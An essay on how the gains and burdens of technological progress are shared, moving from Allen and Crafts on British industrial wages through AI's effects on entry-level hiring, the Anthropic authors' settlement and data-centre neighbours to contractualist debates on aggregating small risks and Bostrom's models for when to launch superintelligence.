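British industrialisation eventually made almost everyone richer, so it is a natural test of whether the gains from progress even out. In 1845, near the start of that improvement, Friedrich Engels described workers in misery while industrialists grew rich. Allen (2009) argues in *Engels' pause* that Engels was largely right about the decades before he wrote. Real wages grew by only 12 per cent from 1780 to 1840, while output per worker grew by 46 per cent. Over the next sixty years wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123 per cent compared with 90.

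The worst stretch was from 1800 to 1830, when real wages did not grow. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half in the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20 per cent to over 40.

Allen explains both the pause in wage growth and the later rise in wages with one model. New machines and growing cities needed a lot of capital, which raised the return on capital and shifted income to its owners, who saved and invested part of that income. By the middle of the century, there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages could rise along with output. In the model, population growth was also necessary for the pause. When Allen removes it, wages keep up with output fairly well.

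If this is correct, the workers' poor decades helped make their grandchildren's good ones possible, much as in Herzen's picture of the caryatids. Allen says wages could not have kept pace with output, because owners needed the extra income to save enough for investment. This would make compensation more expensive than the Kaldor–Hicks test suggests, since taxing profits to pay workers would have slowed the growth that later raised their wages. But his model assumes that savings come from property income. A government that taxed the owners' spending, or borrowed to invest, might have left workers better off while slowing growth less than a tax on profits would.

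Economic historians dispute the figures. Allen took his 12 per cent from an index by Charles Feinstein. Gregory Clark estimated much faster wage growth, and so did Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, compares these estimates and corrects Allen's output figure:

| Growth in Britain, 1780–1840 | Per cent |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen gives it | 46 |
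| Output per worker, as Crafts corrects it | 39 |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12 |
| Real wages, Feinstein's money wages with Allen's prices | 18 |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35 |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5 |

On Clark's figures, wages rose faster than output and workers gained the most. Allen replies that Clark's price index makes some of Feinstein's data worse, and that even Clark's wage figures show a pause in wage growth. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher estimates, but he thinks the pause was much milder than Allen claimed. From 1770 to 1820, output per worker grew by 15.9 per cent and real wages by 11.6 per cent. The gap widened after 1820 but had nearly closed by 1850.

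Crafts also finds that labour's share of income rose slightly, from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, while profits grew at the expense of landowners. Labour's share could rise even though workers' purchasing power lagged behind output, because the price of what workers made fell relative to the price of what they bought. Cotton cloth became much cheaper, and Britain exported much of it, so some of the benefit presumably went to foreign customers, whom the British government could not have taxed.

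Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, still describes the average real wage as flat from 1770 to 1840, and as flat again in Britain and America since the 1970s. Crafts's account of labour's share seems stronger, since he could use price data that didn't exist in 2009. But his figures don't support the claim that gains even out within a lifetime. They suggest that wages rose slowly mainly because there was so little growth to share, which does not compensate someone who lost her trade in the meantime. Crafts fairly points out, in the period's favour, that the population was growing so fast that, on earlier patterns, real wages would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820.

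Averages also don't show how much the people hurt most lost. Handloom weavers' earnings fell by more than half in the first decades of the century, and a weaver who was 20 in 1800 was 60 by the time Allen's pause ended. In 1835, Parliament rejected a bill to protect the weavers' wages. The state could pay compensation on a huge scale when it wanted to, since two years earlier Parliament had granted £20 million to slave owners for the abolition of slavery. That money went to people who had violated rights, and the people they had enslaved got nothing.

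### Jobs that nobody got

Part of this history may now be repeating with AI, although the evidence is still unclear. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, published a joint report on white-collar work in the United States. Its main finding is that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from workers whom employers never hired, not from layoffs.

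They suspect AI but don't attribute the whole gap to it. Higher interest rates may have discouraged hiring, and companies that hired heavily during the pandemic may be returning to normal. The report has some evidence that points more directly to AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it hardly changed across the wider economy. This suggests AI may have contributed, though some of the same industries probably also hired the most during the pandemic.

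Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, had already found signs of an effect in payroll records. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to others, while employment of experienced workers held steady. They allowed for shocks that hit whole firms, which makes interest rates a less likely explanation. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than helping people do it.

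By contrast, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Recent graduates did no worse relative to older graduates, or to young people without degrees, than in previous summers, even when the figures included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The findings could all be correct if young people who can't get office jobs are finding other work. In that case, many of them have lost the start of a career rather than an income, a loss that unemployment figures will not show.

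Compensating these people is possible in principle but hard to arrange. A translator with thirty years' experience can show what she has lost, but someone who applied for forty jobs and got none can't show that AI was the reason, or that she would otherwise have been hired. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Even if Congress extended it to AI, people whom nobody had hired would have no lost job to claim for.

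*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million for education and training, and that its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation. That is about $330 for each of the 1.5 million missing jobs. The money is useful, but it will pay for programmes rather than cover anyone's losses, and nobody has offered the affected workers compensation that they could accept or refuse.

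The economic adviser Gene Sperling thinks cash would be the wrong remedy. Irwin and Brown report that he wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education. When employers compete for workers, people have more choice and can demand better pay. Governments also wouldn't have to identify who had lost out, since anyone who needed a job could take one. But the proposal would do less for someone who wanted a particular career, such as law, than for someone who just wanted a job.

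### What authors received

Unlike the weavers and the graduates, authors had a property right. In 2024, three writers sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training AI models on books was fair use, a kind of copying that US law allows without permission. He also allowed Anthropic to scan books it had bought. But he held that neither of these findings excused building a permanent library out of pirated copies.

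Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion in instalments over two years, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. It covers about 482,000 works and pays about $3,000 for each before legal costs. Authors usually have to share this money with their publishers. Many of the seven million copies were duplicates. Others were of books that didn't qualify, often because nobody had registered the copyright in the United States in time, and the authors of those books get nothing from the settlement.

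Compensation was clearly possible here, and for the copying itself it looks generous. A pirated copy costs an author at most one sale, and $3,000 is four times the minimum that US law normally sets for an infringed work. But Nozick's farmer would ask what the authors could have charged if Anthropic had come to them first. One known market price comes from 2024, when the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors a deal with an AI company, which would pay $5,000 per book for three years of use in training, half of it to the author. Authors could refuse, and some did. The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future training, so the two sums aren't for quite the same thing.

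The total makes authors' acceptance of the settlement look clearer than it is. They could opt out and sue separately, but anyone who did nothing gave up their claims over the past copying. Doing nothing is weak evidence of consent, particularly from people who may never have opened the notice. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers brought their own suit against Anthropic and several other AI companies. They complained that the settlement's $3,000 was only 2 per cent of the $150,000 a court can award for wilful infringement.

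The settlement also does not cover what many authors fear most, that AI will write books and articles that compete with theirs. Since Alsup found the training lawful, an author whose book Anthropic bought second-hand and scanned is, like the weaver, owed nothing, however much work she later loses to the model.

### Living near a data centre

People who live near the data centres that run AI bear burdens that most users never notice. Some are small and spread widely, such as higher electricity costs. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the electricity grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, estimated that data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for the year from June 2025. That is about $140 per resident, although businesses pay part of it and many of the data centres don't run AI. Virginia's legislative auditors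 estimated in 2024 that a typical household could be paying an extra $14 to $37 a month by 2040.

Data centres can also harm their neighbours, who may have to live with constant noise from cooling equipment or exhaust from generators. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to power a large data centre close to Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had a lot of polluting industry. The turbines ran for about a year before the county granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025.

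Companies and local governments offer something in return, mostly through taxes. Data centres provide more than a third of the general budget of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has allowed the county to cut the tax rate on homes. Memphis decided to spend a quarter of the city property tax it receives from xAI on neighbourhoods within five miles of the site. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of its electricity, and to stop seeking local property tax cuts. If it does both, its neighbours will at least not be subsidising it.

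Compensation for higher bills is possible because a regulator can charge data centres more. Nozick's test for pollution was whether those who benefit from it would be willing to pay enough to compensate the people it harms, and companies that spend billions of dollars on a single site could probably pass. It is harder to put a price on noise, and money is poor compensation for asthma.

People have responded differently to these offers. In Prince William County, Virginia, many landowners asked the county to rezone their land so they could sell it to data centre developers at a high price. Neighbours who weren't selling sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county hadn't given proper notice of the hearing. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents helped block or delay between May 2024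 and March 2025.

The landowners in Prince William could name a price and refuse a bad offer, which is what Nozick wanted for the farmer. Their neighbours had only a public hearing and the courts. Tax revenue doesn't make up for this, because it goes to the whole county. A family that can hear the fans at night gets the same tax cut as one ten miles away.

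## Small risks to many people and large losses to a few

A family living next to a data centre can tell in advance that it will hear the fans. With many other burdens of technology, a large number of people each run a small risk, and nobody knows beforehand whom it will harm. Even philosophers who agree that we should be able to justify our choices to each person disagree about this kind of risk. Some judge a choice ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, and others ex post, by how each person fares in the end.

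### A million people and ten deaths

A new service might save each of a million people a few minutes a day but give each of them a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) cites about one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States, which makes using the service roughly as dangerous as taking a hundred trips. Many people would think the convenience was worth that risk.

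Ex ante, the service is a good bet for everyone if the minutes saved are worth the risk, so nobody has a strong complaint against it. Ex post, it looks much worse, because we should expect about ten people to have died so that others could save a few minutes a day. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is only about 1 in 22,000. Each person who dies seems to have a far stronger complaint than any user would have had about doing without the service.

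Ex post assessment takes these deaths seriously, but it seems to forbid too much. In an example that Francis takes from Johann Frick, a vaccine would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, but would carry a one-in-a-million risk of killing each child. Every child has good reason to want the vaccine. Yet it will kill about a hundred of them, and someone who weighs each death against one other child's illness at a time would have to withhold it. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends ex post contractualism as a viable view, while granting that it seems to prohibit a range of valuable activities that most people consider permissible.

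Ex ante and ex post assessments can also differ in the opposite direction. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, the philosopher Emma Curran describes a million people, exactly one of whom will die of a disease, though nobody can find out who. A pill would protect them all but cause nausea, and for each person the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death. Everyone therefore has a reason ex ante to refuse the pill, but ex post, refusing it means that one person dies to spare the others nausea. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) argues that ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions in many cases where saving the greater number conflicts with saving those most at risk, but that it may not be a complete ethics of risk.

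If the company can justify its service to each user as a good bet, it can give the same justification to the users who are harmed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists therefore cannot explain why the victims of risky but useful practices should receive reasonable compensation. A defender could reply that the service would have been an even better bet for each user if it had included cheap insurance. But this reply gives no reason to compensate people who bear the risk without using the service.

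### Ten patients or a hundred million people

The choice between ex ante and ex post also affects how much we should spend on preventing disasters. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a philanthropist who can afford only one of two projects. He can treat ten patients who will die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it. Or he can fund AI safety research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe facing a country of 100 million people.

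The research lowers each person's risk by one in two million. Across 100 million people, that saves 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment would. Someone who adds up everyone's expected gains would fund the research. Curran argues that anyone who limits aggregation must treat the patients instead, whether they judge ex ante or ex post, and whether they reject aggregation entirely or allow it only among claims of similar strength.

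She uses Arthur's choice as a model for the dispute over longtermism, the view that we should often give priority to the very distant future because so many people may live in it. We can usually change any one future person's prospects only slightly, so the case for trying depends on adding up a huge number of tiny gains.

Before the outcome is known, each patient stands to gain almost a whole life, while each member of the public stands to gain a one-in-two-million chance of one. If Arthur compares their claims one at a time, each patient's claim is about two million times as strong as that of any member of the public.

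Limited aggregation would let the public's claims add up if they were relevant to the patients' claims. To test whether they are, Curran asks, as Voorhoeve does, what someone may do for his own sake. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road, with nobody else around to help. Visibility is poor, so there is a very small chance that a car will kill him if he crosses. Most people would say he must cross anyway. If so, nobody may let another person die to avoid a tiny risk of death, just as nobody may do so to avoid a headache. Curran concludes that no number of such risks can outweigh the patients' deaths. She adds that nobody will experience the sum of a hundred million small changes in prospects.

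Harry's case is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who adds up every claim would also tell him to cross, since the child has far more at stake than he does. We learn more by imagining that saving the child would expose 100 million people to separate one-in-two-million risks of death, so that about 50 of them would die. Saving her then seems wrong, which suggests that we can't always ignore risks that Harry should ignore. This test is also imperfect, because it involves causing deaths rather than failing to prevent them.

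Ex post assessment, which counts deaths, would support the research more strongly if each person's risk were independent. We would then expect about 100 people to die without the research and about 50 with it, and Arthur could tell the patients that he had saved 50 people instead of 10. But Curran's catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or nobody, so there is no possible outcome in which Arthur saves 50 people.

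Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, compares two ways of reducing the risk to a thousand people. If they are all on one ship and we make it 0.1 percentage points less likely to sink, we have a 0.1 per cent chance of saving anyone. If they each have a disease and we lower each person's separate risk of dying by the same amount, we have a better than 60 per cent chance of saving at least one of them. Either way, we save one life in expectation. Moreno thinks most work on AI alignment and extinction resembles the ship case, though she would still support it where it had a good enough chance of succeeding.

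Curran therefore counts 100 million ex post complaints of death, but discounts each by 99.99995 per cent, the probability that the research makes no difference. Compared one at a time, these complaints are weaker than the patients'. She argues that limited aggregation does not change this result, because Arthur can't justify himself to the patients by pointing to people who would otherwise have died when he is almost certain that there would have been none. And nobody may leave a stranger to die just to reduce their own risk of death by one in two million.

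A longtermist might object that real catastrophic risks are much larger than one in a million. Curran answers that the strength of people's claims depends mainly on how much we can reduce a risk, not on how large it was to begin with. She allows that we might owe extra help to future people who would otherwise be very badly off.

The philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk raised a different problem. We could decide which complaints are relevant before discounting them, and the public's complaints would then be relevant because they concern death. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path over a remote island, which would save travellers a lot of time but create a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the island's only inhabitant. If his possible death counts at full strength when we decide what is relevant, the travellers' convenience is irrelevant and nobody could ever open the route.

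### Identified and statistical lives

Arthur's patients are identified lives because he knows who will die without help. Statistical lives are those of people who will die but can't be identified in advance. Ex ante assessment gives identified people a very large advantage, and many philosophers think this is its worst fault.

In Francis's example, a lottery will choose 800 of New York's eight million residents to die. A rescuer can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, so Ted has by far the strongest ex ante claim, and the rescuer should apparently save him. Unlike in Arthur's case, the other choice is certain to save hundreds of people. Francis points out that with a large enough population, the same reasoning would favor saving Ted's left hand over saving a trillion lives.

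Frick accepts that we should save the 800. He thinks ex ante claims are only one part of morality, and that we also have reasons to care about how well people fare. Francis objects that these further reasons would have to let many deaths outweigh one without letting headaches outweigh a death. They would then be a complete account of limited aggregation under risk, and ex ante claims would add little to it.

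Ex ante judgements can also change when someone learns who will be harmed. Suppose the deaths among the service's million users depend on a rare gene, and a blood test can identify the ten people who have it. The company could justify the service to everyone before the test, but not to those ten afterwards, although the service would kill the same people either way. It seems perverse for a company to have a better justification because it never ran the test.

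### Small risks that still count

Francis treats cases like Arthur's differently. In one case, Deaths vs Risks of Death, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will be killed, while 100 Texans face certain death. A rescuer can either remove the risk to the New Yorkers, which saves 800 people in expectation, or save the Texans. The most common ex ante and ex post views both favour saving the Texans, but Francis argues for helping the New Yorkers.

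In the lottery case, if we should save the 800 rather than Ted, each New Yorker's claim must be relevant when weighed against a certain death, even though her own risk is only 1 in 10,000. Francis adds the principle that the strength and relevance of a person's claim can't depend on how many other people's claims we could satisfy at the same time. A New Yorker's claim would then be just as relevant if she were the only person in the lottery, or if everyone's risks were linked so that all eight million died or none did.

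Francis uses the same principle against ex post views. Suppose 99 million people each hold one of 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. A rescuer can stop the draw or save 99 million other people from a broken finger each. The draw has a 99 per cent chance of killing someone, so an ex post view requires the rescuer to stop it, just as if Ted held all 99 million tickets.

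But if only Bill had to enter, with a single ticket, the rescuer could surely prevent the broken fingers. Bill's risk is smaller than that of an average car trip, and we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital even though this slightly endangers pedestrians. His risk is the same however many other people hold tickets. If their tickets made his claim stronger, we would no longer be assessing people one at a time. Ex post theorists can say that the strong claim belongs to whoever will die, but Francis replies that none of the 99 million people faces a 99 per cent risk.

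How, then, can Bill's risk be relevant to a certain death and yet too weak to make broken fingers irrelevant? Francis answers by separating different kinds of strength. Whether a claim stays relevant depends on how badly the person could be harmed, however unlikely the harm is. Its power to make other claims irrelevant and its weight in the total both depend on the harm multiplied by its probability. In Arthur's case, the public's claims stay relevant because death is at stake, and together they outweigh the patients' claims by 50 to 10. The distinction also avoids Curran's problem with the flight path, because the islander's tiny risk is too weak to make the travellers' convenience irrelevant.

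The table below compares the views. The ex ante and ex post columns cover versions of those views with limited aggregation or none, and the last row involves a very large number of migraines.

| Choice | Adding up | Ex ante | Ex post | Francis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patients, or research against a shared risk | Research | Patients | Patients | Research |
| Ten patients, or research against independent risks | Research | Patients | Research | Research |
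| Ted, or 800 random New Yorkers | The 800 | Ted | The 800 | The 800 |
| One random Californian's life, or migraines in Texas | Migraines | Migraines | The life | Migraines |

The last row shows the main drawback of Francis's view. One Californian is certain to die, but because nobody knows which one, enough migraines can outweigh the death. Francis defends this with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. Air pollution killed around 3.3 million people in 2015, and if pollution is proportional to spending, making these systems causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year. Few people conclude that we must stop making them, though more would if the manufacturing killed several known people with a rare allergy. Francis describes people's reactions fairly, but they may never have thought about the pollution.

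Francis also has to reject Curran's use of the Harry example, since on this view a tiny risk of death *is* relevant to a certain death. The view can still explain why Harry must cross the road, because his one small claim weighs much less than the child's.

### Bednets and a billion-dollar cure

Charitable donors face a version of Arthur's choice. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, argues that contractualists should generally support groups like the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides bednets, over work to prevent human extinction. It starts from the idea that preventing a few grave harms matters more than preventing any number of trivial ones. Fischer and his co-author then apply similar reasoning to large and tiny chances of the same harm. If Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people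 each have a 1 per cent chance, we should probably protect Amy, even though we would expect two deaths among the 200. Finally, they argue that bednets reduce some people's risk of death by much more than work to prevent extinction reduces anyone's.

They concede that AI could be an exception. If AI is likely enough to kill people now alive, and a project can reduce that risk by enough, contractualists should prefer the project to bednets. They doubt that most people's estimates are high enough for this.

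Some readers replied that the argument doesn't support bednets either. One imagined Mary, who will die of a rare disease unless someone spends a billion dollars on curing her. At about $3 a net, the same money could buy some 330 million bednets and save tens or even hundreds of thousands of lives. But a net might lower its owner's risk of dying by at most 0.3 percentage points, so Mary has by far the strongest ex ante claim.

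Fischer endorsed another reader's suggestion that a risk of death, however small, could be relevant to a certain death. The claims of people who need bednets then add up and outweigh Mary's. But this is Francis's conclusion, and it undermines the case against preventing extinction. If tiny risks of death are always relevant, the claims of everyone a catastrophe might kill also add up, and Arthur should fund the research. Fischer could say that a 0.3 per cent risk is relevant and a one-in-two-million risk is not, but he would have to explain where to draw the line and why.

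He also called the problem of statistical lives bad but not a dealbreaker. He thinks every moral theory has some terrible implications, so he would rather consult several than rely on one. He still finds it compelling that we should protect the people we know to be most vulnerable. As one theory among several, contractualism gives donors a reason not to spend everything on preventing extinction, a much more modest conclusion than the title suggests.

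### Protecting humanity from catastrophe

Critics of aggregation usually want to protect individuals, such as the translators, from being outweighed by large groups, but in Arthur's case the same reasoning leaves the large group unprotected. A reader asked Fischer what contractualists would say about climate change or war between great powers, where one person's efforts make little difference to anyone. Fischer answered that we may not owe it to anyone to work on these problems when other people have more pressing needs. The reader pointed out that if everyone accepted this, nobody would work on them.

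Curran discusses a similar worry in her chapter on future people's complaints. A volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing the ten million people in a nearby city. An engineering project would protect them, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, but the money could instead cure one dying patient, Donald. Contractualism seems to favour Donald, although most people would expect a government to fund the project.

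Curran's main reply is that contractualists can assess whole programmes instead of single projects. A country that prepares for many floods, earthquakes and eruptions can be nearly certain of saving lives at some point, so it can justify the programme ex post. Curran doubts that this works for catastrophes in the far future, because each project has so little chance of success that we would need an impractical number of them. She also admits that a useless project could be justified just by being part of a useful programme.

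AI safety may be more like preparing for natural disasters than Curran's example suggests. If governments could together cut the risk of AI killing everyone now alive from 5 per cent to 4, each person would gain 20,000 times as much as in Arthur's case. Harry could probably refuse to cross a road that had a 1 per cent chance of killing him, so by Curran's own test these roughly eight billion claims might be relevant. Her argument is much stronger against a single donation with a minute effect than against a large joint effort. But a joint effort may consist of many contributions that each have a minute effect.

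Curran argues only against the idea that beneficence, the duty to help others, requires us to give priority to the far future. She sets aside prudential reasons, so a country could still pay for safety research because its citizens want to protect themselves. She also grants that future people have the same kind of claims as people now alive, and argues that these claims are weak only because we can do so little for each person. Arthur merely fails to prevent a catastrophe, so his case does not show what a company may do if it creates the risk.

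Even with these limits, the conflict is serious. Heikkinen's *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (2022) also disputes the claim that longtermism is compatible with most plausible moral theories. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, suspects that rejecting longtermism on principle creates worse theoretical problems than accepting it, and that critics would do better to question whether we can help future people. Curran thinks a plausible theory should forbid letting someone die to spare train passengers a delay, and should at least permit reducing catastrophic risks, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

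The same reasoning weakens the case for speeding up progress. Curran considers projects that would bring progress forward by, say, five years. These may be more likely to succeed than attempts to prevent a distant catastrophe, but she expects them to make each person's life only slightly better, so nobody has a strong claim to them. Some people could gain much more, such as patients who would otherwise die before a cure arrived, and their claims would be stronger if we could expect to help them. But someone who rejects AI safety research because it does too little for each person cannot then defend faster AI development by adding up small conveniences for billions of people.

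## People alive now and the long-term future of humanity

One of the largest benefits people hope to get from advanced AI is a cure for ageing, which might give each person alive today centuries more life. Someone who had to justify their decisions to each person separately would have to take claims to such a large benefit seriously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated how soon to launch superintelligence if those are the stakes. In 2003 he had reached a much more patient conclusion because he was counting people who might live in the future, not only those alive now.

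Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, takes the impersonal view, which counts possible future people. Bostrom concluded that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. As an invented example, suppose people could flourish for another 100 million years, with the same number alive at any time. A one-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of that future's value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of it, enough to justify a delay of up to a million years. Everyone now alive would die during such a delay, but on this view they are a tiny fraction of the people who count.

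Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist, and it often favours developing superintelligence quickly. He has not renounced the impersonal view. He planned to analyse the timing from that view too, but left this for later work that he says might never get done.

The two papers reverse the usual sides in arguments about progress. Critics of progress tend to speak for individuals who would lose by it, such as the handloom weavers, while its defenders point to the future of humanity. With superintelligence, concern for individuals favours speed, because they will die if they wait too long, while concern for humanity's future favours caution, because humanity can survive a delay longer than any individual's life.

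### The simplest model

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people would live for another 40 years on average without it, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes that, with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, so people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

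Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Each person then has a chance of 1 − x of getting the 1,400 years, so launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Bostrom also gives a general version:

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly risk of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The quality weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If the yearly risk never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give an m₀ of 1/40 and an m₁ of 1/1,400. The rest of a person's life is worth q₀/m₀ without a launch and q₁/m₁ after a successful one. Under the formula, launching is better when (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the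 threshold for x rises from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent.

The highest acceptable risk is much lower if superintelligence does little about ageing. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, that limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. Bostrom told critics that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

The model also assumes that everyone gets the new medicine. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter suggested that it might reach only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires. In that case, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours even if the launch were perfectly safe, and almost any risk of everyone dying would be too high.

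Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for severe heart disease that will be fatal if untreated. About 170,000 people die every day, so doing nothing is not safe. But a surgical patient has normally agreed to the operation, and nobody else dies if it fails. A failed launch of superintelligence would also kill healthy people who would rather have waited, and there would be no later generations.

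### How long to wait

People don't have to choose between now and never, because they could wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. To maximise life expectancy, they should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The top of the fraction is the extra yearly risk of dying that people bear while they wait. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent. That means waiting 8 months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50.

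Both very slow and very fast research favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, people should launch at once if research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, because waiting achieves little. If research removes 90 per cent a year, they should wait only 1.7 years, because the risk soon becomes small.

Bostrom then adds three complications. The first is discounting, which counts a year of life for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years at full value, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. This cuts the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. The original figure therefore depends mostly on centuries of life that many people may not value much today.

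A better life after the launch has the opposite effect, and Bostrom considers the case where life is twice as good. He also allows for risk aversion. He notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, and that most would value ten extra years more if they expected to live another 30 years than if they expected to live another 1,390. He represents this with a curve based on studies of how people value length of life.

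Each row in the table below adds one assumption to those above it. The second column follows from Bostrom's formulas, and the waits apply if research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year.

| Assumption added | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (life expectancy only) | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
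| 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

The waits are fairly similar in all four rows, so Bostrom concludes that these complications don't overturn the basic result. But the waits end while the danger is still very high. Even with risk aversion, someone who starts with a risk of 50 per cent or more should launch when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 21 per cent.

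The death rate in the model is also too high. A yearly risk of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. The actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.8 per cent of the population, because most people are still too young to be in much danger. With 0.8 per cent in the formula instead of 2.5, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent, not 18.6. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is then about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true wait would be slightly shorter, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. So even if only existing people count, the case for launching within months is weaker than Bostrom's figures suggest.

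The same formula shows why the impersonal view favours much longer waits. Suppose we replace each person's risk of dying with humanity's risk of extinction from other causes, at an invented 0.1 per cent a year, and assume that a successful launch would remove nearly all of that risk. It is then best to launch when the risk from AI has fallen to just under 1 per cent, which takes about 29 years if it starts at 20 per cent. Humanity loses much less by waiting than individuals do because it does not age.

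Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already reached a similar result by weighing the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk. Binder therefore warned that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because a technique that makes a launch somewhat safer could also persuade such people to go ahead sooner.

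### A pause before deployment

The models so far assume that safety research makes steady progress. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once researchers had a finished system to study, then slow down as they ran out of easier problems. In his examples, research reduces the risk by 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, and by 25 per cent a year for the next year. The rate is then 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and 2 per cent after that.

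This favours a short pause between finishing the system and deploying it. In one scenario, the system is five years away and research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then. The best pause is about 9 months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50 per cent. If people could also speed up development, the best plan in the model would be to finish the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, for either starting risk. Bostrom sums up the advice to develop quickly and then pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

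The exact pause lengths in Bostrom's results depend on his assumptions and are a poor guide to real AI systems. Many pauses last 1.3 years because he assumes the two fastest stages of research are over by then, and many others last 6.3 years because the next stage ends at that point. It is plausible that researchers would learn a lot from studying a finished system, since engineers often learn more from testing a real machine than from planning one. But if they learned less than he assumes, people who had rushed to build the system would have given up years of preparation for little benefit.

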